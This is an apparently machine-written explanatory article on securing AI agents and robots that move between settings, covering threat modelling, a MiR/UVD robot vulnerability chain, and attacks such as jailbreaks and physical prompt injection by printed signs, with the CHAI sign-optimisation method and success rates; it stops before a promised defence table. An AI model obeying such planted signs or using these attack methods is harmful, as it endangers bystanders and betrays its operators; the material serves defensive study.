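# Security of AI agents that move between warehouses, hospitals, roads and computer systems

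## What a portable agent is and what it depends on

A portable agent is an AI agent that works in more than one setting, or whose model or running software moves between machines. "AI agent" here means a system that uses software tools or motors to carry out tasks for someone and works out the steps itself. A setting is a place or digital environment, together with the networks, equipment, people and rules the agent encounters there. For example, a warehouse, an operating theatre and a company's email system are three different settings.

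Moving such an agent raises a security problem because much of what protects a machine is outside it. A warehouse may have a fence, a private radio network, staff who know to keep clear of the robots, and a supervisor near a stop button. These protections stay behind when the robot moves to a hospital, so it can be far less protected there even though its code is unchanged.

### Three kinds of portability

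Sometimes an agent's whole body moves with it between settings. A delivery robot might load at a depot, drive along a pavement and ride a hospital lift in one morning. Its sensors, motors, computer and model stay the same, but the network, the floor, the bystanders and the people entitled to give it orders change.

Sometimes engineers move only the model, installing it in a different body. Google DeepMind describes a single Gemini Robotics model that works on two fixed two-armed platforms, ALOHA and Bi-arm Franka, and on Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot. The bodies differ in reach, weight, strength and camera position, so the same output can have different consequences. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that even on a single robot, a small change in its pose or in the material it touches can turn a safe action into a hazardous one, and a change of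 body is much larger.

Running software also sometimes moves between machines, an idea that goes back to the mobile software agents of the 1990s. The machine an agent is running on at a given time is called its host. When the agent moves to a new host, it takes its memory and half-finished task with it, and it may also take its credentials, which are the keys, certificates or tokens that prove identity or grant permission. An office agent could start a job on a cloud server, continue on a clinic's own computer because patient records are not allowed to leave the building, and finish on a doctor's tablet. The agent's owner would want to know that the clinic's computer has not been compromised before sending credentials there. Attestation helps with this by providing signed evidence from the computer's hardware about which software the computer has started.

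A single job can change the place, the model and the host. For example, a company might truck a humanoid to a second factory, install a newer model on it and copy over the memory of the robot it replaces.

### From a command to a movement

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a robot to take the blue crate to packing station 3. Installations divide the work differently between machine, site and cloud, but a common arrangement looks like this.

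On site, the worker's headset or tablet sends the request to a server, which checks the worker's credential. The fleet manager, the server that assigns jobs and routes to a group of robots or vehicles, picks an available robot. Some operators run the fleet manager in the building, and others rent it as a cloud service.

A large planning model in the cloud breaks the request into steps. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. It interprets the user's instruction, observes the room, plans the steps, passes each movement to a second model and tracks progress until the task is finished. If the planner runs in the cloud, the robot sends the worker's words, and probably camera images, outside the building.

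The second model then takes over, running on the machine or on a server close to it. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and language instructions directly into robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. In that model, a network of about four billion parameters processes the images, the text and the robot's current joint angles. A smaller network of 860 million parameters then produces a "chunk", a short run of future motor commands. A robot often carries out only the beginning of a chunk before checking its cameras again. OmniAct, a research model from the University of Washington and other institutions, predicts 31 steps and executes eight (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *OmniAct*).

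Middleware, which also runs on the machine, carries those commands to the motor drivers. It is software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors, and ROS 2 is the best-known example. The drivers turn the commands into electric current, the arm lifts the crate, the cameras record the changed scene, and the loop starts again.

A well-designed machine also has a separate, simpler safety controller that can limit or stop the machine regardless of what the AI model commands. When a laser scanner detects a person's legs too close to the wheels, the safety controller can cut motor power without any input from the model.

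Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, m the history and memory, o the raw sensor readings, s the agent's picture of the world, h its internal reasoning, p the plan, a the action command, r the state of the robot and x the state of the physical surroundings. The subscript t counts time steps. Many of the arrows cross a trust boundary, a point where information or control passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Liu and colleagues sort the attack surface, the places where an attacker can first affect the system, into twelve groups. They also note that a model going directly from images to motion may never expose s, h or p, which leaves no written plan for a person or a checking program to inspect before the arm moves.

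A software-only agent follows much the same path, but without motors. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides it into a model, the guardrails around the model, a "harness" that manages planning and memory, and the external tools the agent can call. The agent's characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the model to treat text or speech from an untrusted source as an instruction. In the Forum's example, an email from a stranger contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent follows them, collecting sensitive messages and forwarding them to the attacker. The damage depends heavily on where the agent runs. An injection may achieve little if the agent has narrow permissions in a closed-off environment, but it could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes to the system if the agent has wide access to files and stored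 credentials.

### What different agents depend on

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers (physical parts, system software and middleware, decision-making, and cloud services) and applies the scheme to a connected autonomous vehicle. The vehicle row below draws largely on that paper, and the software-only row draws largely on the Frontier Model Forum's account. The warehouse and surgical rows describe plausible installations, and real products differ.

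| Agent | Network | Positioning | Supervision | Updates | Nearby people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Site Wi-Fi to a fleet manager | Stored map, floor markers, laser scanner | One operator for many robots | Through the site's server, between shifts | Trained staff, visiting contractors |
| Surgical assistant | Hospital network, ideally not essential during an operation | Camera view and joint sensors, relative to the patient | A surgeon, continuously | Scheduled, with checks before clinical use | An anaesthetised patient and the theatre team |
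| Autonomous vehicle | Mobile links for maps, fleet data and remote diagnostics | Satellite and inertial sensors, cameras, radar, lidar | A driver or remote staff | Over the air | Strangers with no training |
| Software-only agent | Internet and connected tools | None in physical space | User approval at chosen steps, activity logs | Provider changes the model or tools remotely | None at risk of a collision, but many whose data it can reach |

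A protection usually depends on the condition described in one of these cells. A rule that lets a warehouse robot move fast in marked lanes relies on staff knowing what the markings mean, so it doesn't protect hospital visitors, who don't know them. Losing the network can halt a whole shift for a warehouse fleet that gets every route from a server, but it is only an inconvenience for a surgical arm that does all its computing locally.

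### The basic security terms, and how they conflict

Security specialists usually start from three properties. Integrity means data, software and commands remain as authorised people made them. Availability means the system works when someone needs it, and confidentiality means only authorised people can read what it holds. For machines that move, Liu and colleagues add physical safety as a fourth property an attacker may target.

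Traditionally, safety deals with accidents and random faults, while security is a separate field that deals with deliberate attacks. (Feng and colleagues point out that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.) In a robot, the two overlap. An attacker's laser pulse or an unlucky reflection can make a vehicle's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, miss an obstacle, and the resulting collision is the same.

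The four properties often conflict. A robot that rejects every message without a valid certificate has good integrity, but when the certificate expires, the fleet stops. Video from an operating theatre helps investigators find out why a robotic arm moved wrongly, but it also records the patient. A login screen keeps strangers away from the controls of a surgical robot, but it adds a few seconds' delay when a surgeon needs the arm out of the way.

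Stopping is the hardest case because the safe state, the condition a machine should enter when something fails, differs between settings. A slow warehouse robot can usually stand still. Stopping in the fast lane is dangerous, so a car needs to reach the roadside. A surgical arm that freezes with an instrument inside a patient may cause harm, so a surgeon must be able to withdraw it by hand. An attacker who can trigger a stop at will can also take the machine out of service without defeating any other protection.

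To decide which of these conflicts matters where, an engineer writes a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, what those attackers can do and what harm could follow. Coverage is the share of threats in a setting's threat model that have a protection shown to work in that setting. In an invented example, a robot moves from a warehouse to a hospital. The warehouse's threat model lists 20 threats, and tests there have shown working protections against 15, so coverage is 75%. The hospital's lists 25 threats, and only 10 have a protection shown to work in a hospital, so coverage falls to 40%. This measure is crude because it counts a stolen map and a crushed hand as one threat each, but it does quantify the protection lost in the move.

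### How far portability has come

Robot control software has mostly been specific to one type of robot, and Parada still calls the transfer of learned skills between bodies "incredibly difficult". But progress has been quick. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics 1.5, a vision-language-action model that learns across different robot bodies, or "embodiments". Its July 2026 successor, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a humanoid's whole body as well as other two-armed robots. A smaller version runs on the robot without a network connection and adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

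Some skills now transfer to a new robot without any examples from that robot. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to fold laundry mostly on small, light two-armed robots, with no laundry data from the UR5e, a larger and heavier two-armed robot. On the UR5e, the model folded shirts with 80% success. Ten expert human operators, who knew the small robot well and were also trying shirts on the UR5e for the first time, had 80.6% success. On the small robot, people often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model grasped straight down, which suits that arm better. This matters for security because someone who had checked the model's folding motions only on the small robot would not have seen this grasp.

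OmniAct, published in November 2026, covers a wider variety of bodies by training one model on about a million generated robot arms in simulation. The model receives a description of each arm's joints and their position relative to the cameras. With simulated arms and scenes not seen in training, it succeeded in 63.0% of attempts, against 57.9% for the next-best method. With a real arm that was new to it, it completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials, while a rival whose training had included that arm completed seven. The joint description also needs protection, because a wrong camera position or joint limit in it would presumably cause wrong movements even if the model were sound.

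These results are still exceptional. *Cloak* (2026), a paper on moving skills between grippers, observes that most multi-robot models need fresh data or an additional trained module for each new robot. Claims of transfer also confuse moving a familiar body to a new place with moving to a new body. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates the two and gives the example of V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that copes with new scenes but on a type of robot it had already trained with. A hospital that borrows a robot from another hospital needs evidence about new places, and evidence about new bodies will not help it much.

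Software-only agents, such as assistants, web-browsing agents and coding agents, already move easily between digital settings and are in everyday use. Robot models that work across different bodies are at an earlier stage. Any developer can try Google's planning model, but in July 2026 the company offered the models that move the robot only to early-access partners. Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November, is likewise open to Google's robotics partners. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports a trial of that model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in assembly order with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it involved or how fast the line ran. π0.7 and OmniAct are research projects.

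The headline figures for all of these models measure whether the robot completed its task. A model could fold shirts just as well on a heavier arm while the speed and force limits were still set for the lighter one, and the success rate would not show the mismatch.

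## Writing a threat model for each setting

A threat model should catch an agent still using a speed limit set for a lighter robot arm, provided someone writes a new model when the agent moves. *RHM 0.4*, a robot security manual (Mayoral-Vilches, 2022), reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the analysis was any good.

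It helps to write the threat model for an agent that changes settings in six steps. The team first lists what it must protect, then everything the agent depends on and who controls it. Next, it marks the trust boundaries and identifies the attackers and the access each of them has. Finally, it traces each attack to the harm it would do and identifies the safe state. The order matters because a team that begins with attackers may think only of internet hackers and overlook a danger that begins when a visitor opens a door.

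### One flaw in two robots

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company, makes wheeled robots that carry loads around factories and warehouses. UVD Robots, also Danish, mounted UV-C lamps on the MiR100 and sold the result to hospitals, where it drives into rooms and disinfects surfaces once staff have left. In June 2020 the security company Alias Robotics published 14 vulnerabilities in MiR's robots. *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* gives the security company's account. Alias Robotics sells a product to protect the same robots, so it had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but MiR has since confirmed the flaw relevant to this section.

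That flaw is listed as CVE-2020-10279 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. MiR's controllers ran Ubuntu 16.04, a general-purpose version of Linux, with default settings that were not secure enough for a robot. Someone with limited access to the operating system could use those settings to gain access they had not been granted, or to make the robot unavailable. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose entry appears in GCVE's *RVD#2569* (2020), lists ten affected products, including five MiR models and the UVD robot. Since both robots have the same flaw, the differences in danger come from what UVD Robots added to the base and from where each machine works.

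### What needs protection, and who controls it

A threat model for a warehouse would first list what needs protection, including the staff near the robot, the flow of goods, the stored floor map and the credentials for the site network. For a hospital disinfection robot, the list starts with people's skin and eyes, because UV-C light can severely injure both. It also includes the disinfection itself and the record of it. UVD Robots' *UVD Robot B User manual* (2019) describes a disinfection report that appears on the operator's tablet at the end of each run. An attacker who falsified that report could cause harm without the robot touching or irradiating anyone, because staff could put the next patient in a contaminated room.

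The second list covers dependencies. The UVD robot depends on the MiR base for movement and on a tablet to start the lamps. The tablet also hangs on the door to detect movement, so the robot needs a working wireless link to it throughout the run. A UVD technician draws the maps and sets up the network with the hospital's IT department.

A threat model also needs to cover who controls each item. In 2020, the base ran software written by MiR, and UVD Robots had built the disinfection system on top. According to Alias Robotics, MiR said that requests and liabilities should go to its distributors, and that it did not give end users release notes or vulnerability advisories. A hospital could therefore depend on software from a company it had never dealt with, and not be told when that company fixed it.

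Some security specialists build the entire threat model on the list of assets. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, sort the assets of an AI system into eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details attached to outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for validating or monitoring the system
- the results of that validation or monitoring
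- hyperparameters, which are the design and training settings

For each vulnerability, the team records which assets an attacker could affect and what the attacker could do to them. The three Intel researchers distinguish nine such capabilities. Four involve reading an asset, from seeing all of it to observing only how often the system uses it. Four involve changing an asset, and the last concerns its availability.

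An attacker who controls one part of a system usually has weaker control over the parts it affects. For example, an attacker who can rewrite the training data can only influence the resulting model. Someone who can rewrite a tool's description can add text to an agent's input, but can't read or replace the rest of that input.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start with the vulnerabilities a team has already found in a product and ask which attacks those would make possible, so the team can reuse one analysis as new attacks appear. The more common approach is to start with a known attack and work out how someone could carry it out against the product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the team then has to re-examine the whole product for each new attack, including parts it may have no way to inspect.

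Their treatment of closed components from suppliers is especially useful for portable agents. The team writes down and justifies its assumptions about the component. Suppose the hospital adds a cloud planning model so that nurses can direct the robot by voice. A good threat model would state, "We assume the provider cannot change the planning model without telling us." Someone can check that assumption against the contract, and check it again when the robot moves to a hospital with a different contract. Drawing the cloud as an unlabelled box would amount to trusting all of its output, even if the threat model described the ward in detail.

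### Where an attack gets in

The third step, marking trust boundaries, is harder than it looks because one attack can cross several. Liu and colleagues, at Wuhan University, classify an attack by the first boundary the attacker compromises. Suppose a stranger tapes a printed order to a hospital wall and a robot follows it. If the robot read the words correctly, perception worked, and the mistake was to treat the sign as a valid order. The entry point is then the meaning of objects in the surroundings. If the stranger instead put up a pattern that corrupted the camera image, the entry point is perception. The robot might take the same wrong turn in both cases, but the first needs a rule about whose instructions to follow and the second needs more robust vision.

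For difficult cases, they give twelve questions to ask in a fixed order, and the first "yes" identifies the entry point. The first question is whether someone planted the malicious influence during the model's training or distribution. A hidden behaviour planted in training therefore counts as a supply-chain attack, even if a spoken phrase or a coloured mug triggers it months later.

They write each attack as a record with four parts:

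A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the first compromised boundary, M the mechanism, P the path through later parts of the system and E the final effect. Keeping B₀ separate from M avoids the common mistake of confusing where an attack enters with how it works. Prompt injection, for example, is a mechanism, and the injected text could come from a user, a screen on the wall, a stored document or another robot.

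The survey covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026. It groups twelve attack surfaces into five layers, and the table shows how many records involve each surface.

| Layer | Attack surface | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, data and components | 16 | 12 |
| Incoming information | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
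| | Signs, screens and objects with meaning | 10 | 5 |
| | Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| | World state, location and joint readings | 4 | 8 |
| Decision-making | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| | Goals and plans | 17 | 22 |
| | Action commands, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| | Messages between agents or robots | 4 | 4 |
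| Physical execution | Motion control and availability | 5 | 18 |

Attack research focuses on sensors and action commands, each of which appears in half of the records. Defences focus more towards the end of the chain, with three quarters of them covering action commands. This is sensible because a check there can block a dangerous movement whatever went wrong earlier. But the check may not detect a false memory or a forged location, and if it is too cautious, it will keep stopping the robot unnecessarily.

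The attack column counts the surfaces that attacks reached as well as the ones where they began, so it does not rank entry points. One record can list several surfaces, and the column adds up to 149, or about 2.6 surfaces per attack. All 29 attacks listed under action commands also involve at least one other surface, often a user instruction or a camera.

The counts don't measure danger either. As Liu and colleagues point out, vision-language-action models are a popular subject, and researchers can easily build benchmarks for images and actions. Few papers deal with persistent memory, cloud interfaces or fleet coordination, although these may matter a great deal in working installations. The taxonomy has no separate surface for the operating system, so CVE-2020-10279 fits best under middleware, networks and cloud services, which has only six attacks and two defences. A warehouse that ranked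 its threats by the number of papers would put this flaw near the bottom.

Starting from assets is better when a team moves a model between hosts or relies on a supplier that won't open its system, because much of the analysis carries over and the assumptions are explicit. Starting from the first boundary is better for deciding where to place a protection or working out how an incident began. Neither list of categories is enough for the hospital. All eight asset types are parts of an AI system, so a team that used only those would not list the patient's eyes among the things to protect. The twelve surfaces cover only ways into the robot, so they leave out the person who walks into the room.

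### Who can reach the flaw

Severity scores for CVE-2020-10279, on a scale from 0 to 10, differ because the people scoring it had different attackers in mind. GCVE lists scores of 10.0 from Alias Robotics and 9.8 from NVD, both for an attacker who can reach the robot over a network and has no account on it. *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a score of 8.4 for an attacker already on the machine. That score assumes the attacker needs no privileges, although CISA describes the attacker as "authorized". Two other flaws in the advisory have the same impact but do require a local account, and CISA scored those 7.8.

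Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) itself took the narrowest view. Its *PSA-010* (2021) argues that the flaw is relatively difficult to exploit because only the company's support staff have access to the operating system. Customers use separate accounts on the robot's web interface.

That assumption about attackers is clear, but a later discovery undermined it. Lockheed Martin's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found that a logged-in web user could run commands on the operating system. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MSA-16* confirms this for all software before version 3.0.0. The web interface also comes with default passwords, and according to MiR's *PSA-003*, an attacker on the Wi-Fi network could use them if the owner hasn't changed them. An outsider within radio range of a robot with old software and default passwords could therefore get the foothold that CVE-2020-10279 requires.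 The high network scores were more accurate than MiR's explanation suggested, although the attacker would need to exploit other weaknesses first.

In May 2020, a vice-president of UVD Robots told Alias Robotics that, as he understood it, a device had to connect to the internet to be at risk, and that the UVD robot worked without an internet connection. But staff connect the tablet to the robot over the robot's own Wi-Fi. Alias Robotics found that the MiR100 came with a wireless access point whose default name and password had appeared in old user guides. Unless someone had changed that password, an attacker could connect from the corridor.

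The settings differ in who or what can usually reach the agent. In a warehouse, that means employees, contractors and delivery drivers, along with any infected laptop on the site network. The operator knows most of these people and can remove them. A hospital has to admit patients and visitors, some of whom stay for days.

Liu and colleagues rank attackers by how much they can access. At the lowest level, an attacker can only talk to the robot or move objects in front of it. At the highest, the attacker has access to its network links and credentials. A visitor in a waiting room who joins the robot's Wi-Fi moves most of the way up this scale.

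### From the flaw to the harm

The fifth step is to trace each attack through to the harm it would cause to a person, to property or to the work. An attack that changes a robot's plan may still cause no harm, because the robot may lack the skill to carry out the new plan or may meet an obstacle first. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring separately how often an attack changes the plan and how often it produces the attacker's intended physical result.

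In the warehouse, the likely harm is delay. Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack* gives this as the main concern for MiR's customers, since an attacker could hold up materials and reduce production. At one factory in Mexico, seven MiR100s worked three shifts a day, which left little time to catch up after a delay.

A collision is also possible, but the attacker would probably have to disable the safety controller too. CISA reports, as a separate flaw, that robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on that controller, so an attacker on the robot's internal network could effectively disable the emergency stop. Alias Robotics notes that the robot would go on navigating normally, so staff might not notice the problem until someone stepped in front of it.

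The hospital analysis depends on whether control of the base also gives control of the lamps. UVD Robots describes three protections that use different components:

- The robot's software allows the lamps on only during normal operation, with low processor use, a live link to the tablet and the start-up steps done in the right order.
- Separate hardware requires someone to press a physical button on the robot. It then waits eight seconds by default so that the person can leave, and switches the lamps off after 30 minutes at most.
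- The tablet on the door stops the run if the door moves or the link fails.

This design works well against some attacks. If an attacker overloaded the processor, the lamps should go out, so this half of the flaw would leave the room unfinished but burn no one. The vice-president also told Alias Robotics that the lamps could not start unless someone pressed the button, which would make it hard for a remote attacker to switch them on.

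But staff press that button before every ordinary run. The danger comes later, if someone opens the door while the lamps are on and the stop signal fails. An attacker who controls the computer handling that signal might be able to block it. The manual doesn't identify the computer that runs the software protection, so a hospital would have to ask whether it is the one with the flaw. On its product page, UVD Robots describes sensors on the robot that stop the lamps immediately when someone enters, and the hospital would have to ask the same question about the computer that handles them.

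A threat model for a hospital robot can easily leave out people who come near the robot but don't use it. A team will naturally list the cleaner, who has the tablet and follows the checklist, and the technician, who has a password. But a confused patient who comes to the door looking for a toilet is the one who gets hurt. Bystanders' privacy is also at risk. Staff steer the robot from the tablet using its 3D cameras, so an intruder in the system might be able to see into a ward.

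The four-part record compares the two settings. It assumes old software, unchanged passwords and a UVD robot that kept MiR's web interface. The priorities in the last row are judgements for a typical site of each kind.

| | MiR100 in a warehouse | UVD robot in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Web interface, from the site's or the robot's Wi-Fi | Web interface, from the robot's Wi-Fi |
| Mechanism | Default password, command injection, then CVE-2020-10279 | The same |
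| Path | Operating system, ROS, motors | Operating system, ROS, motors, and possibly lamp control and reports |
| Likely effect | Late deliveries, a copied map | Unfinished disinfection, a blocked corridor |
| Worst effect | A collision, if the attacker also disables the safety controller | UV-C injury, or a patient in a room wrongly reported as disinfected |
| Safe state | Stand still | Lamps off, then clear of doors and corridors |
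| Priority | Change passwords and isolate the network now, update at the next planned stop | The same, but first find out whether the flaw reaches the lamps, and post someone at the door until then |

The last step is to define the safe state, because it depends on the harms already identified. A UV disinfection robot is most dangerous when its wheels stop but its lamps stay on, and one that shuts down completely in a doorway may block a patient's bed on the way to surgery. To reach its safe state, the robot therefore has to turn off its lamps first and then move clear of any doorway.

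The priority of this flaw depends on how the robot is used as well as on the type of building. A hospital that runs the robot only in a locked, empty wing at night is at less risk than a factory where a stopped robot halts the assembly line. Taking the robot out of use also carries risk. In the spring of 2020, when hospitals were using these machines against the pandemic, it would have left rooms without UV disinfection.

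### What MiR has repaired

Mobile Industrial Robots repaired CVE-2020-10279 in version 2.8.3 and replaced Ubuntu 16.04 in version 3. An owner who stopped at 2.8.3 would still have the command injection problem, which lasts until 3.0.0. The default passwords affect every version, so the owner has to change them.

It is less clear how far MiR has fixed the robots' ROS interfaces, which an attacker could reach without logging in. CISA's 2021 advisory gave 2.10.2.1 as the first unaffected version. But MiR's *PSA-004*, revised in September 2025, still lists all versions of the robot software as affected. For the fleet manager, it lists versions only up to 3.0.0.

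The published information doesn't establish whether CVE-2020-10279 affects a hospital's older UVD robot. MiR's advisory covers MiR robots and MiR's fleet manager, and doesn't mention UVD. NVD lists the UVD robot, but gives 2.8.1.1 as the last affected version for all ten products, a number apparently copied from the MiR100. The hospital needs the version number of the base underneath the lamps, and probably has to get it from UVD Robots. *Third generation of UV-C disinfection robot available from UVD Robots* (Demaitre, 2020) reports that the company had a new model by September 2020, but that doesn't fix the robots hospitals already own.

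### Reusing an old threat model

Some of a site's threat model can be reused at the next site, but less than it first appears. Suppose a logistics company lends three MiR100 robots to a hospital to carry linen, and sends its threat model with them. The hospital can keep the software versions, the list of known flaws and the names of the suppliers, after checking that they are still current.

Most of the rest of the old threat model describes the warehouse the robots have left. "Private site Wi-Fi" may now refer to a network that medical equipment also uses. "All persons on the floor have completed robot training" is false when visitors are present. "On fault, stop in place" was sensible in a marked lane, but in a hospital it needs an exception for fire doors and the route to the operating theatres. The old document probably doesn't mention patients, so any coverage figure based on it would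 leave out the threats to them.

A threat model can go out of date even if the robot stays in the same setting. Of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected, 30 date from 2026, so a threat model from the end of 2025 predates more than half of them. Most of these attacks concern AI models that the MiR100 didn't have in 2020. If the hospital later adds the voice planner, the attacks become relevant and the team has to go back to the first list.

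## Attacks through the agent's model

A voice planner exposes a robot to attacks that work through the AI model itself, so the attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in Ubuntu. The same attacks can work in any setting where the model is used, because the weakness is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that installs the model on a second robot usually copies most of those weights unchanged.

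There are four main kinds of attack, and each requires the attacker to control something different.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A way of giving the agent instructions, such as its microphone or app | The model carries out a request it should refuse |
| Prompt injection by sign or speech | Something the camera can see or the microphone can hear | The model understands the words correctly and wrongly treats them as an order |
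| Adversarial image or object | Something in the camera's view, plus a similar model to design it on or a way to query the target | The model misjudges what is in front of it |
| Hidden trigger | Some of the training data or the tuning process, and later the trigger itself | The model behaves normally until the trigger appears |

### Requests that get past a model's refusals

A jailbreak is a request phrased so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In 2024, two projects extended jailbreaks from chatbots to robots. RoboPAIR automated the search for wording that would make a robot behave dangerously. BadRobot highlighted a mismatch between a model's words and its actions. Liu and colleagues note that a jailbreak that would produce only unsafe text in a chatbot can make a robot switch targets, leave its route or handle something dangerously.

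Both projects assumed an attacker who could address the robot as a user. Gaining that access is much easier with a hospital robot that answers anyone who speaks to it than with a warehouse robot that takes orders only from logged-in headsets.

Later work removed that limit by putting the attacker's words on signs. Researchers also moved from attacking planners that write out their steps to attacking vision-language-action models. Jones and others (2025) adapted jailbreak techniques to these models and gained complete control over the robot's actions, according to *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026). Refusal training is unlikely to help much there, because a model that outputs only motor commands can't refuse in words.

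Refusals have another weakness in an agent that moves between settings. "Leave the trolley by the double doors" is a harmless request in most warehouses, but in a hospital it could block a fire exit. A defence that checks only the wording will miss this danger. *PROTEA* (2026) describes a defence in which a second language model checks each planned action against an updated record of the relevant objects, and execution halts if the model judges the action malicious. This requires an extra model call at every step, and halting may itself be unsafe.

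### Signs that the model reads correctly and wrongly obeys

The best-known experiments with signs are in *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI") by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025). Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software, but can put a sign in view of its camera. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and can test images on the same model beforehand.

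The attack has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short phrases. A program pastes each phrase into several photographs, queries the target model for the action it would take, and returns the result to the language model to improve the next proposal. The second stage searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works on as many of the photographs as possible, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the vehicle will be when its camera captures the sign.

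Burbano and colleagues tested three agents: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a drone system called CloudTrack looking for a police car, and a driving agent called DriveLM. They ran each with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They also printed signs for a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another car. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search.

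| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack, simulated images | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM, street photographs with the sign pasted in | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

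Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving images (see the "no sign" columns), so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The image sets are also small, with about a hundred pictures across the first three tests.

The paper sign, camera and poor lighting in the robotic car tests were real, but the percentages count the model's answers to photographs, not collisions. The only test in which the sign changed a whole journey took place in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared it safe.

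In its explanations, GPT-4o correctly identified the car ahead and the risk of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that driving forward was safe. The sign's wording mattered more than its design. In the landing test, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, which could help an attacker in places where few passers-by can read them.

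Samarakoon and colleagues, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, studied more closely why models obey. They photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables from above, with a robot arm beside it and a printed note below the sorting baskets. They then asked three models which item the arm should pick up and where it should go, but the arm never moved. They tested each model with 20 hostile notes and one harmless one, using three layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and ten repeats, for a total of 5,670 trials.

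The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the errors the attacker wanted. Success rates varied widely between hostile notes. Five imitated ordinary labels and never worked. Notes that posed as a message from an operator, a safety system or the robot's own software succeeded 57% to 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

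When the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule, Gemini's overall failure rate rose to 41.2%, from 21.3% with the shortest command. Notes that rewrote the rule had never worked before, but now succeeded in 38% of Gemini's trials, apparently because the command now contained a rule to rewrite. A team that writes longer instructions to help a robot cope with a new site should therefore also test them against signs.

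Samarakoon and colleagues divide the success rate into two parts:

P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of its explanations and followed 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, so it both mentioned and followed the note in about 27% of cases. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but followed a smaller share of the notes it mentioned (56.4%), which gives a similar total of about 29%. For Qwen, the figures were 24.2% and 20.7%, or about 5% overall.

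In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, which is good evidence that the model had read it. But a model that didn't mention the note may still have read it. The answer format put the explanation last, after the choice of basket, so a model could have read the note, ignored it and left it out of the explanation. The "mentions" figure therefore probably underestimates how often each model read the note.

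*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model's internals nor the user's request, and reports over 80% success on a camera-equipped ground vehicle despite changes in distance, lighting and blur. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models of the kind used in wearable devices and found that signs worked better when their text suited the scene, and when the user wanted a judgement or directions. An attacker would therefore probably need different signs for a hospital ward and a loading bay, even if the model were the same.

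### Defences against signs

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences on the same notes. The first added a warning to the model's instructions, telling it to ignore any text in the scene. In the second, the same model checked the plan against the operator's command in a separate call. The third used text-recognition software to cover all writing before the model saw the image. The table gives the attack success rate with each defence.

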